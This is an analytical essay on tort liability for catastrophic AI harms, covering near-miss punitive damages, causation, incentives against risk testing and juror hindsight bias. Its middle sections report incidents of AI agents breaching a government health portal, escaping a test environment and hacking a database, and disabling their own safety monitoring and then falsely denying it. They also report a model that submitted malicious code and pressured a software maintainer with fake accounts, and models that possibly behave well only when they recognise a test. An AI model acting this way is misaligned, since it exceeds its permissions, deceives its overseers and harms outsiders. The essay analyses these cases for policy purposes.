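The best precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). An oil and gas company made a false claim to some drilling rights, and its victims spent $19,000 defending their title. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 526 to 1. The leading opinion considered how much the scheme would have cost the victims if it had worked. It also quoted the example of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably make him pay thousands of dollars. Weil wants similar treatment for a developer whose system happens to injure only a hundred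 people.

Later decisions limit the support *TXO* provides. In *Gore*, the Court explained that the ratio in *TXO* was no more than ten to one once potential harm was included. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that potential harm means potential harm to the plaintiff. Juries may consider the danger to others only in judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Almost all of Weil's trillion dollars represents harm to people outside the lawsuit.

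At $10 million per life, a $1 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. If it struck Americans at random, each participant would have had less than a one-in-3,000 chance of dying. This weakens the argument a participant could make that the catastrophe might have killed them too, and that $20 million is only twice the value of a life.

Weil acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples, though he says some precedents support them. He also told AXRP that a statute could meet much of the Supreme Court's concern by warning companies in advance. A statute would help with fair notice, and if it also set large civil penalties for the same conduct, it would help with the third test in *Gore*. But it would not remove the rule against punishing a company for harm to people outside the case. A legislature might avoid that rule by having the state collect the money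 as a penalty, but the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines would then apply. As the law stands, a 200-to-1 award in the clinical trial case would probably not survive an appeal.

### Malice and recklessness

Before ratios matter, a plaintiff has to show that punitive damages are available. Courts usually require malice or recklessness, which are much harder to prove than negligence. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, as Ramakrishnan quotes it, requires outrageous conduct that stems from an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". A developer that had run the usual safety tests would rarely meet this description. Even under strict liability, punitive damages would depend on serious fault.

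Weil would abolish the state-of-mind requirement for punitive damages. He argues that if punitive damages exist to correct weak incentives, a court should ask whether compensation alone deters enough, and the answer does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. State courts could make this change, but he thinks they are unlikely to. They could not easily confine it to AI, so it would affect all of tort law. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises this as one of its main objections to the proposal. Weil expects the wider effects to be small, because regulation already displaces tort suits over many other catastrophic risks.

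He therefore looks mainly to legislatures, though he concedes that when they change tort law, they almost always make suing harder. He hopes that if politicians become alarmed enough to consider banning large models, making developers pay will look moderate by comparison. The bills he has helped write in Rhode Island and New York are more modest. The podcast host Nathan Labenz says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that they would make a developer strictly liable when its model does something that would be a tort if a human did it, and no user or intermediary intended or could have anticipated the result.

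Ramakrishnan thinks existing law would sometimes allow punitive damages. He writes that a developer would "invite a punitive damages award" if it defended itself by saying that it released a dangerous model because it could not make the model any safer. That seems right where the developer's own tests had predicted the failure. But the jury would then be punishing the developer for what it knew, and current law does not require jurors to set the award at the expected cost of a catastrophe.

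### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

The $2 billion award depends on the jury's finding of a 0.2% risk. A finding of 0.02% would reduce it to $200 million, and a finding of 2% would raise it to $20 billion. Informed people's estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by larger factors than these.

Weil suggests building the estimate from specific routes to catastrophe. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, would estimate the chance that the system could take each route and the chance that it would if it could. If these chances were 4% and 5%, that route would contribute a 0.2% risk. Adding up the expected harm from every route they identified would give a minimum for *N*, since they might have missed some. The jury would then choose a figure from the range that a reasonable person could have reached with the information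 the developer had at deployment.

He defends the exercise by arguing that every policy for reducing AI risk assumes some estimate of its size, and that regulators must make theirs before anything has gone wrong. He also argues that individual juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not systematically biased, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

The information advantage is smaller than it first appears. *N* is the risk as it should have looked at deployment, so Weil says evaluators may use the failure to decide which routes to examine but must not treat its occurrence as a reason to raise their probabilities. He told AXRP that the failure can reveal what the developer should have known. A jury would have more time and evidence than a regulator, but when estimating probabilities it would have to set aside the most vivid fact in the case, that the failure happened.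 Experiments on hindsight bias test whether jurors can do this.

Inaccurate risk estimates also matter more than Weil allows when a company might be unable to pay. Suppose juries are equally likely to estimate a risk at 0.02% or 0.38%. The awards would be $200 million or $3.8 billion, which average the correct $2 billion. But a company with $2 billion in assets could pay only $2 billion of the larger award, so its expected payment would be $1.1 billion.

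In a reply to Frazier on the Institute for Law & AI's website, Weil argues that liability works without prior agreement about the size of AI risks, because courts respond to individual plaintiffs' injuries. This is true of compensatory damages, but *N* cannot be measured from any injury, so the jury would have to settle the same dispute about the size of the risks that divides the experts.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a more mechanical rule to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Punitive damages would rise by a set formula with each item the case matched on a checklist of ways that AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It weights every item equally, and some items, such as whether a system improves itself, do not have yes-or-no answers. He would welcome a statute with a better formula and quantities that juries could estimate, but he does not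 think anyone has one yet.

Trout doubts that awards calculated this way would make developers more careful. He expects the estimates to be improvised and erratic, and he suggests that a company might find powerful lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He proposes instead that developers above a size threshold pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run, whether or not a near miss has occurred. Instead of a jury, a government agency would estimate how costly various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the probability of those disasters in a regular survey.

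The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most others to answer honestly then does best by answering honestly too. Developers would still gain from understating their own risks, so Trout would consider ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

Weil prefers taxes for problems like climate change, where every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage. He argues that AI models of the same size can differ greatly in danger, and that nobody can measure the difference before deployment. This is a fair objection to Trout's scheme, which recommends a fee based on computing power. Trout himself criticizes the fees nuclear operators paid for government cover because they depended on a plant's power output and gave operators little reason to take more care. To avoid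 the same fault, his survey would have to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. But the fee has a clear advantage over Weil's award, because a developer would pay it even if its model gave no warning.

### Removing the warning instead of the danger

A developer could respond to near-miss awards by preventing near misses while leaving the chance of catastrophe unchanged. In the clinical trial, the developer might add a filter that blocks dishonest messages to patients without altering whatever made the system prone to deceive. Weil calls this a Goodhart problem, after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for changing it.

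If *C_T* means expected harm, his formula removes part of this temptation. A developer that halves the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5%, without reducing the catastrophic risk, faces an award of $40 billion instead of $20 billion, so its expected punitive payment remains $2 billion. If *C_T* means the harm actually done, the award stays at $2 billion and the developer saves $100 million by suppressing half of the warnings.

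Even the better reading fails in two situations. A company with $20 billion cannot pay the larger award, so halving the chance of a near miss saves it only $1 billion. A developer that eliminates payable harms owes no punitive damages, because nobody has a case to bring. Weil concedes the second point in the post that sets out the formula. He responds by putting heavy weight on the elasticity, but the formula uses the elasticity only to divide the award among plaintiffs, as the billing example showed.

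Ramakrishnan suggests other grounds for extra damages that legislatures might consider. A developer would owe them if it failed to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or if it had not hired credible independent experts to look for risks of that kind. It might also owe them after a catastrophe if it had not used a precaution that a comparable developer used. A jury could decide these questions without estimating the probability of a disaster, and hiding a near miss would become expensive. However, the awards would not be calibrated to the size of the risk, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change can fully correct liability's incentives.

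### Whether warning shots occur

Near-miss awards can deter a developer only from risks that tend to produce near misses. Weil (2024) acknowledges this limit of his own approach in *The limits of liability*. He thinks the approach can work without many near misses, as long as a developer believes its system would probably cause a harm whose damages it could pay before it caused a catastrophe.

Weil expects some warnings to come from systems with narrow or short-term goals. The clinical trial system might not mind getting caught once the trial was over. Other warnings might come from failed attempts to escape human control, where a system swindled people to gather resources or took over the server it ran on before its operators shut it down. But in an essay for Noema, he describes a more dangerous system, which understood its situation better and might serve its users faithfully until it could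 break free. Victims would have nothing to sue over until it was too late. He hopes that even if one system gave no warning, a very similar one would, so developers would still have reason to guard against the failure.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its own agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases are evidence against the idea that AI systems will show no sign of trouble before a catastrophe. But such signs don't necessarily lead to lawsuits, and the best-known incidents would make poor test cases for Weil's proposal.

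In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An agent that enters a government system without permission is plausibly a near miss, and better controls on what agents can reach would probably reduce larger risks too. But it is hard to identify an injury that a court could compensate. Ramakrishnan points out that American tort law offers no remedy for some conduct that might violate the federal statute against hacking. He cites a 2003 decision in which California's highest court refused to treat unwanted emails as a trespass because they had not damaged or impaired the recipient's computers. Australian law might be more generous, but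 minor effects would still mean small compensatory damages and therefore an enormous ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

Two of OpenAI's other disclosures are more relevant to loss of control. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied having done so. Precautions against this behaviour might do much to prevent a catastrophe. But nobody outside the company appears to have suffered a loss, so there are no compensatory damages to put into Weil's formula.

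A test by the UK AI Security Institute comes closer to the clinical trial example, because it involved deceiving an outsider. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. If the code had damaged someone's computers, the victim could have sued for the loss. Anthropic could have responded that a government body was running the test, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often described the scenario as a test. They may have become safer, or better at recognizing tests and behaving well during them, and a developer would benefit from either under Weil's scheme.

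Unlike these incidents, lawsuits over chatbots and suicide involve a plaintiff with a grave injury. The claim in the Raine case that OpenAI rushed its safety evaluation might also support a finding of recklessness, and longer testing could reduce other dangers. But the model in that case, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024, and a jury would have little reason to find that releasing it risked a trillion-dollar catastrophe. *N* would therefore be close to zero, and Weil's formula would add almost nothing to the damages.

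People must also know about a near miss before they can sue over it. The Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

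## Proving causation, and the incentive not to find out

Victims who learn of a disaster still have to connect it to an AI developer. A developer's conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Proximate causation then limits liability, so that a developer does not pay for every remote or unforeseeable consequence of its conduct.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a regional electricity company's control systems and destroy equipment, causing $2 billion in damage. The developer could have spent $10 million on a safeguard that detects and blocks people preparing such attacks, but it released the model without one. To win a negligence claim, the victims must show that the criminals used this developer's model and could not have carried out the attack without it. They must also show that the safeguard would have prevented the attack, and that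 the criminals' decision to attack does not relieve the developer of responsibility.

### From the attack to the developer

If the criminals used the model through the developer's servers, the developer may have logs of what they asked it to do. If they downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own computers, probably nobody else has a record.

Investigators can sometimes trace a harm to a particular AI system. Ramakrishnan cites a February 2026 Bloomberg report that a hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. He also cites a technical timeline from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. Smaller crimes are harder to trace. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the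 thief used AI, let alone which system. Weil expects AI harms to be more concentrated and easier to trace, though not perfectly, than climate harms, which are extremely hard to link to particular emissions. That seems right for a blackout, but less so for many small frauds.

Even if the model is known, the developer can argue that the criminals were skilled enough to manage without it, or that they would have used a rival's model. Victims will struggle to refute this if the police never catch the criminals. This gets harder as dangerous abilities spread. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model, and that open-source Chinese models would do so within a year and a half.

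Next, the victims have to show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the harm from the attack, not just that the developer was careless and its model caused the harm. Scholars call this tortious-aspect causation. The developer will say that the criminals would have gotten around the safeguard anyway, perhaps by splitting their request into pieces that each looked harmless.

Victims must show that their claim is more likely true than not, so statistics alone can help them here only if the safeguard would have stopped more than half of such attacks. If it would have cut the chance of an attack from 3% to 1%, it would have stopped two attacks in three, and a jury could find that it probably would have stopped this one. A weaker safeguard that cut the chance only from 3% to 2% would stop one attack in three, and victims with only statistics would always lose. That safeguard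 would still spare the public $20 million in expected harm, so it would be worth having if it cost $10 million, but a developer could leave it out and never pay damages for doing so.

The last dispute is over whether a criminal's choice to misuse AI relieves the developer of liability. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse a defendant only if it could not have foreseen the crime. Experts have warned about the misuse of AI for years, and many developers acknowledge the danger themselves, which makes misuse look foreseeable. But foreseeability is flexible, and judges sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings. States have disagreed about gun makers' liability, and the same could happen with AI developers.

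Ramakrishnan finds better precedents for victims in cases about dangerous materials. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognized that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime does not excuse conduct that was careless because the crime was likely. This rule fits the electricity example well, because the only purpose of the missing safeguard was to stop criminals. It fits theft of a model's weights even better. But a developer that sells access to a useful general-purpose model looks more like a gun maker than a careless anthrax laboratory, and a court worried about losing the benefits of such models might side with the developer.

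Some causal chains are too long for courts to impose liability. In Weil's example, Meta publishes the weights of a model called Llama 4. If terrorists modify the model and use it to build a bioweapon, he thinks Meta could plausibly be liable. But suppose Chinese laboratories learn from the model and catch up with their American rivals, OpenAI rushes to respond, and its next system hurts people. Weil accepts that no court would plausibly make Meta pay, even though it contributed to the harm. He suggests that some direct regulation of open release may be needed to cover this gap.

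### How doubts about proof weaken deterrence

Suppose the developer expects victims to have a 50% chance of identifying its model. If they do, it expects them to have a 60% chance of proving that the criminals needed the model, then a 50% chance of proving that leaving out the safeguard was careless and made the difference, and then a 70% chance of overcoming the argument about the criminals' choice. Each chance is at least 50%, but the victims have to succeed at all four steps, and their chance of doing so is only 10.5%.

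The stronger safeguard costs $10 million and reduces the expected harm to the public from $60 million to $20 million, so its benefit far exceeds its cost. Under negligence, a developer without it expects to pay 10.5% of $60 million, or $6.3 million. If the court accepts the safeguard as reasonable care, a developer that has it owes nothing. The developer would spend $10 million to save $6.3 million, so it leaves the safeguard out.

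Strict liability would double the victims' chance of winning to 21%, because they would no longer have to prove anything about the safeguard. But the developer would also have to pay for attacks that got past the safeguard. Installing it would reduce the developer's expected liability from $12.6 million to $4.2 million, and that $8.4 million saving is still less than the safeguard's cost. The table compares these results with what would happen if one part of the victims' case became easier to prove.

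| Rule and evidence | Chance that victims of a developer without the safeguard win | Liability the safeguard saves | Does the developer buy it for $10 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | 10.5% | $6.3 million | No |
| Strict liability | 21% | $8.4 million | No |
| Negligence, 90% chance of proving that the missing safeguard was careless and mattered | 18.9% | $11.3 million | Yes |
| Negligence, 90% chance of identifying the model | 18.9% | $11.3 million | Yes |
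| Strict liability, 90% chance of identifying the model | 37.8% | $15.1 million | Yes |

Other odds would change the ranking. If victims had only a 10% chance of proving anything about the safeguard, strict liability would save the developer far more than negligence would. The choice between the two standards therefore depends partly on how hard it is to prove that a developer's carelessness mattered.

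### The black box

Weil thinks proving causation is very hard. Ramakrishnan reports his argument as follows. Suppose a model gives someone advice that injures them, and they prove that the developer should have tested the model more. They must still prove that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have found the flaw and held the model back. Nobody can trace how the model's inner workings produced the advice. Weil's summary of his work, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, names the need to prove negligence as one of current law's two main failings, and he proposes strict liability as the solution.

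Lawyers worried about opaque AI systems well before chatbots became popular. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee 2018) gave an early version of the objection. Pinchas Huberman argued that because machines learn, the harm they cause may be impossible to trace to any wrongful act by their designers, makers or users. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin predicted in 2019 that disputes over obscure engineering failures in highly automated vehicles would put "overwhelming stress" on traditional tort law.

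Abraham now takes a more hopeful view of the law's existing tools. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026) that courts can often decide liability without reconstructing how an AI system reached its decision. Negligence depends on whether the defendant's conduct was objectively reasonable, a defective-design claim depends on the product's design, and some intentional torts, such as defamation and invasion of privacy, depend on the outcome. They think the harder problem is deciding which rule should apply to which use of AI. They would use negligence for some uses, products liability or strict liability for others, and new legislation where those fall short.

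Ramakrishnan makes a similar point by comparing AI developers to employers and carmakers. Courts have never understood the neuroscience behind a truck driver's mistake, but they can still decide whether an employer hired and trained the driver carefully. They judge a car's design from the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the car model's accident record. Courts could examine an AI developer's tests, safeguards and release decisions in the same way.

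This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can judge whether a developer was careful. It answers Weil less completely, because he grants that a victim might prove carelessness and asks how they would connect it to the injury. Accident records help if the same failure has happened many times, but a catastrophe may have no precedent. Examining the developer's conduct also can't show whose model a criminal used.

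### When courts relax the rules of proof

In a direct reply to Weil, Ramakrishnan argues that judges have faced this difficulty before and have often made proof easier. When a company fails to warn about a danger, an injured customer ordinarily has to prove that they would have read and obeyed the warning. Few can, so many courts apply a heeding presumption, which lets the case reach the jury on fairly weak evidence that the customer would have done so. By the same reasoning, a court could presume that a developer would have acted on the results of the tests it skipped.

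The closest precedent is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). Doctors at a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her family had to show that the overdose had caused the disease, because a correct dose might also have caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. In the electricity example, leaving out the safeguard was careless because it made attacks like this one more likely, so a jury could find for the victims even if the safeguard would have stopped only one attack in three.

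*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) dealt with an unidentified manufacturer. Many companies had sold DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, and some daughters of women who took it later developed cancer. The daughters could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took decades before. California's highest court let them sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

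Market-share liability would suit AI badly. DES was the same drug whoever made it, so a company's market share roughly matched the harm it had caused. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards. A careless developer with 20% of the market might supply the model for 80% of attacks, but it would pay for only a quarter of the harm it caused, and its more careful competitors would pay for the rest.

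Judges have also relaxed the rules on causation in less famous ways. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain learned that a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier was missing, and did not turn back to search. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but a federal appeals court ordered full damages. The Restatement (Third) of Torts reports that many courts are lenient about causation when a defendant's wrongdoing is clear and the victim has gathered what evidence they can. Juries usually deliver a single verdict on the whole claim, without separate answers on carelessness and causation, which encourages this leniency.

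In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's highest court made the motel prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that should have kept logs and didn't. Victims would still need other evidence pointing to the developer's model to know whom to sue.

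These cases show that the obstacle Weil describes is much lower than the formal rule suggests, but they do not remove it. Ramakrishnan himself calls Calabresi's version especially friendly to plaintiffs, and states apply different rules. Courts also need strong evidence of carelessness before they are this lenient, and the developer controls most of that evidence. Apart from *Sindell*, none of these decisions helps a victim who cannot identify the company responsible.

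### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes that a model's behaviour should sometimes be enough to prove carelessness, to help victims who lack other evidence. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, or agrees with a psychotic man that his mother is plotting against him, the jury could infer that the developer was careless without further proof. He bases this on a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction, and on res ipsa loquitur, an old doctrine under which some accidents are themselves evidence of negligence.

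Courts would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. They could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, whether it violated its users' or society's clear expectations of safety, or whether it acted against the developer's specific intentions for it. In a stronger version of the doctrine, the developer would be liable unless it proved that it had been careful.

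Ramakrishnan thinks victims need this help partly because they may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many of the independent organizations that test frontier models employ people who used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. These organizations also depend on developers' goodwill for access to the models. A victim who has obtained a developer's internal documents might therefore find nobody qualified and willing to explain them to a jury.

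The doctrine would work best when a model misbehaves without being told to. It is harder to apply to the electricity attack. A model that writes an obviously destructive program for a stranger has plausibly malfunctioned, but one that answers twenty ordinary engineering questions has not, even if the answers together enable an attack. The doctrine also provides evidence only of carelessness, not of causation. In its defence to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI alleges that the teenager already had a mental illness, and his family would still have to show that the chatbot made the difference.

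### What strict liability leaves to prove

Under strict liability, victims of the electricity attack would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the missing safeguard mattered. They would still have to identify the model and show that the criminals needed it, as they would under the Future of Life Institute's bill. They would also have to answer the argument that the criminals were responsible.

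The dispute over the criminals' choice might even become harder to win. When judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, they usually consider only the danger of the activity itself, not the danger from other people's misuse. Oregon's highest court took this view of guns in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), which Ramakrishnan cites. A legislature could override such decisions by declaring the release of certain models abnormally dangerous, but it would need to say clearly that developers are liable for criminal misuse.

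Ramakrishnan also suspects that strict liability would not keep questions of fault out of court. If the evidence about causation were unclear, judges would probably still treat victims of a careless developer more generously, only less openly. They might instead stop doing so and dismiss more claims for lack of proof, though he admits this is speculative. The Zuchowicz rule depends on the defendant having been negligent, so a court that never considered negligence could not use it in that form. But strict liability also removes the need for that rule, since its main purpose is to connect negligence to the injury.

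### The advantage of not knowing

Whether victims can prove their case depends largely on what the developer has chosen to test, record and disclose. Ramakrishnan calls this "especially disturbing" because society relies on the developers themselves to discover what frontier AI might do. Thorough testing lets a developer show the jury how careful it was, but the reports may also prove that its model can cause the harm in question and that its staff knew. That knowledge could expose the developer to punitive damages as well as compensation. It can avoid creating this evidence by not running the tests.

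Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) describes the same incentive among chemical companies. People with cancer had to produce scientific evidence that a particular chemical caused it. The manufacturer was in the best position to do the research, but it could usually avoid liability by doing none, because victims and governments rarely did the research either. If it ran tests and found a hazard, it gave victims the evidence they needed, and even an exemplary testing programme did not guarantee it protection from liability.

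In 1984, the US National Research Council estimated how much scientists knew about different kinds of chemicals. Wagner reproduces its figures.

| Type of chemical | Share with no toxicity information |
| --- | --- |
| Drugs and their ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their ingredients | 38% |
| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Unregulated commercial chemicals | 76–82%, depending on production volume |

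The most information existed for drugs and pesticides, which the law generally required companies to test before selling. The least existed for unregulated chemicals, even though a manufacturer could in principle be sued over any of them. The threat of liability had clearly failed to produce much testing, but it is less clear that it had discouraged testing. Tests were expensive and customers did not ask for them, so companies might have neglected them even without the threat of lawsuits. Wagner blames the courts' rules only in part and notes that nobody seemed to have measured their effect on safety testing.

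Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies will resist producing evidence against themselves and pay to discredit public research that suggests they cause harm. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) writes that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that victims need to prove causation.

Her theory applies only partly to AI. She was writing about injuries that appear decades after exposure and could have many causes, and she says it may not hold where harm appears at once or has an unmistakable cause. If an AI system causes a blackout, investigators can start work the same day. But they may lack evidence linking the blackout to a particular model, and for that the developer's records matter as much as a chemical company's research did.

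Wagner also separates questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer, and she objects that courts make victims responsible for both. The distinction is useful for AI. Nobody may be able to explain why a model produced a certain sentence, but a developer can find out fairly cheaply whether a model will help plan an attack on a power grid, and can record who asked.

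AI developers have not consistently behaved like the chemical companies in her account. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point. Anthropic delayed the public release of a model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Ramakrishnan suggests that exposure to tort liability may be part of the reason the industry takes such risks seriously. But such disclosures would also help a victim show that misuse was foreseeable, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against making more of them.

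Lawsuits can also reveal information. Ramakrishnan cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's argument that negligence claims do this better than strict liability claims, because the victim has to investigate how the company behaved. He also cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds's 2016 evidence that private lawsuits helped to start car recalls. Ramakrishnan's own malfunction doctrine would give victims less reason to investigate. He accepts this drawback because he thinks it unfair to make someone with a strong claim do extra work for the public's benefit. Victims would still have other reasons to look for misconduct, such as the hope of larger damages.

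### Would strict liability remove the incentive?

In 1992, Shavell argued that strict liability would lead companies to learn the right amount about the risks they create, because they would have to pay for every accident. Wagner replied that this assumes victims can prove their case without the company's research. If that research is the victims' only evidence, the company can save money by not doing it, whatever the standard of liability.

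Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested in 2024 that strict liability might help with companies' tendency to avoid documenting risks for fear of being found negligent. Ramakrishnan, a co-author, now thinks it would solve part of the problem at most, because evidence of serious fault would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. He adds that evidence of causation becomes more dangerous to a company under strict liability, because a victim has little else to prove.

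The electricity example supports him on this point. Suppose the developer has installed the safeguard, and keeping logs would raise from 50% to 90% the chance that victims identify its model. Under negligence, it would owe no damages with or without the logs, because it was careful. Under strict liability, the logs would raise its expected payments from $4.2 million to $7.6 million, so it would have a financial reason not to keep them unless they helped it prevent attacks.

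Ramakrishnan extends the argument to open release. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer log what people do with the model, so victims will find it harder to prove that criminals used it. Liability may therefore favour the riskier way of releasing a model. He argues that negligence at least counteracts this, because a jury might find the open release careless, while strict liability does not.

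This overstates the difference. A developer under strict liability also has some reason to avoid the riskier release, because it would pay for any additional attacks that victims could trace to it. Under negligence, a jury can find the release careless only after victims have identified the model. Suppose open release raises the chance of an attack from 3% to 5% but lowers the chance of identifying the model from 50% to 10%. Expected harm to the public rises to $100 million. Even if victims who identify the model have a 90% chance of proving carelessness, the developer's expected liability under negligence falls from $6.3 million to $3.8 million. Under strict liability it falls from $12.6 million to $4.2 million. Open release is the cheapest choice for the developer in both cases, before counting its benefits to the public.

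### Making ignorance expensive

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document their models' risks, or treat doing so as evidence of reasonable care. The second option would make it less risky for developers to keep honest records, though a report describing a serious hazard could still be used against a developer that had then ignored the hazard.

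*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that courts should ask whether each person or company acted responsibly given what they knew about the AI system's tendencies, rather than whether anyone could have predicted one particular output. But if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by learning less, so courts would also have to ask what it should have known.

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm. These damages would also make ignorance more expensive, whether paid to the victim or to the government, but he doubts that they could fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant that liability itself creates.

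The arithmetic supports him. His extra damages are due only if a victim wins, which is less likely when nobody knows which model was used. If logs would raise the chance of identifying the model from 50% to 90%, a developer without logs must owe 1.8 times the harm to cancel the advantage of not having them. For the $2 billion attack, that means $1.6 billion on top of compensation, which a large developer could pay. If open release reduces the chance of identification from 90% to 10%, the total must be nine times the harm, or $18 billion. The extra $16 billion would be eight times the compensation, which is close to the most that the Supreme Court normally allows for punitive damages and more than many developers could pay. If nobody can identify the model, the developer never owes the extra damages, so increasing them has no effect.

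Missing records also cause problems outside the courtroom, because insurers need data on past incidents to price their policies. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before any harm occurs, and independent experts or officials to check that they do. The incident-reporting laws in California and New York partly meet this need.

Albert Lin (2010) proposed another way to force chemical companies to test their products. In *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, he argued that courts should treat the failure to test as a public nuisance, a wrong against the whole community. Nobody would have to prove a physical injury, so a company could not avoid liability by avoiding research that might reveal one. Applied to AI, this would let a court order a developer to test a model before it had hurt anyone, but a judge would have to decide which tests to require.

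## Hindsight bias and the competence of juries

Suppose the victims of the electricity attack identify the model and show that the criminals needed it. In a negligence case, the jury must then decide whether the developer was careless to release the model without the safeguard. Jurors are legally required to judge that decision by what the developer knew or should have known at the time, but they also know the attack happened.

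Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely an event looked beforehand, once one knows it happened. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless. Both count against defendants. Hindsight bias does so because the usual test of reasonable care depends partly on how probable the harm was. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if the precaution they omitted would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Jurors who overestimate that probability will blame people for omitting precautions that were not worth their cost.

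This objection comes from general research on tort law, and none of the experiments described here involves AI. In the debate over AI, Dean Ball makes the related complaint that judges and juries lack technical expertise. Weil defended juries in 2024 without mentioning hindsight bias.

### Judging a flood before and after it happens

In the best-known experiment on negligence, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour tape, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator there through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or loose boats threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

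Twenty-five students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The other 51 heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after the city had not hired one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told the trial group to use only what the city could have known when it decided. Only 24% of the planning group would have hired the operator, but 57% of the trial group held the city liable for not doing so.

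The experiment had some weaknesses. The students decided without deliberating as a jury would, and the judge never told them that the bakery had the burden of proof. A trial may also lead people to think about blame when a planning hearing would not.

In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) asked some people eligible for jury service whether a railroad should obey an order to stop using a hazardous section of track, and asked others whether it was liable for punitive damages after an accident there. The two groups differed dramatically on almost every measure. It made no difference whether the accident had caused $240,000 or $24 million of damage. Other research suggests that hindsight bias grows with the severity of the harm, so it is unclear whether a catastrophe would make it worse.

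Later work confirms the bias but suggests it is usually smaller than in the drawbridge experiment. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies on many subjects and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. By a common conversion, the drawbridge result is about twice that.

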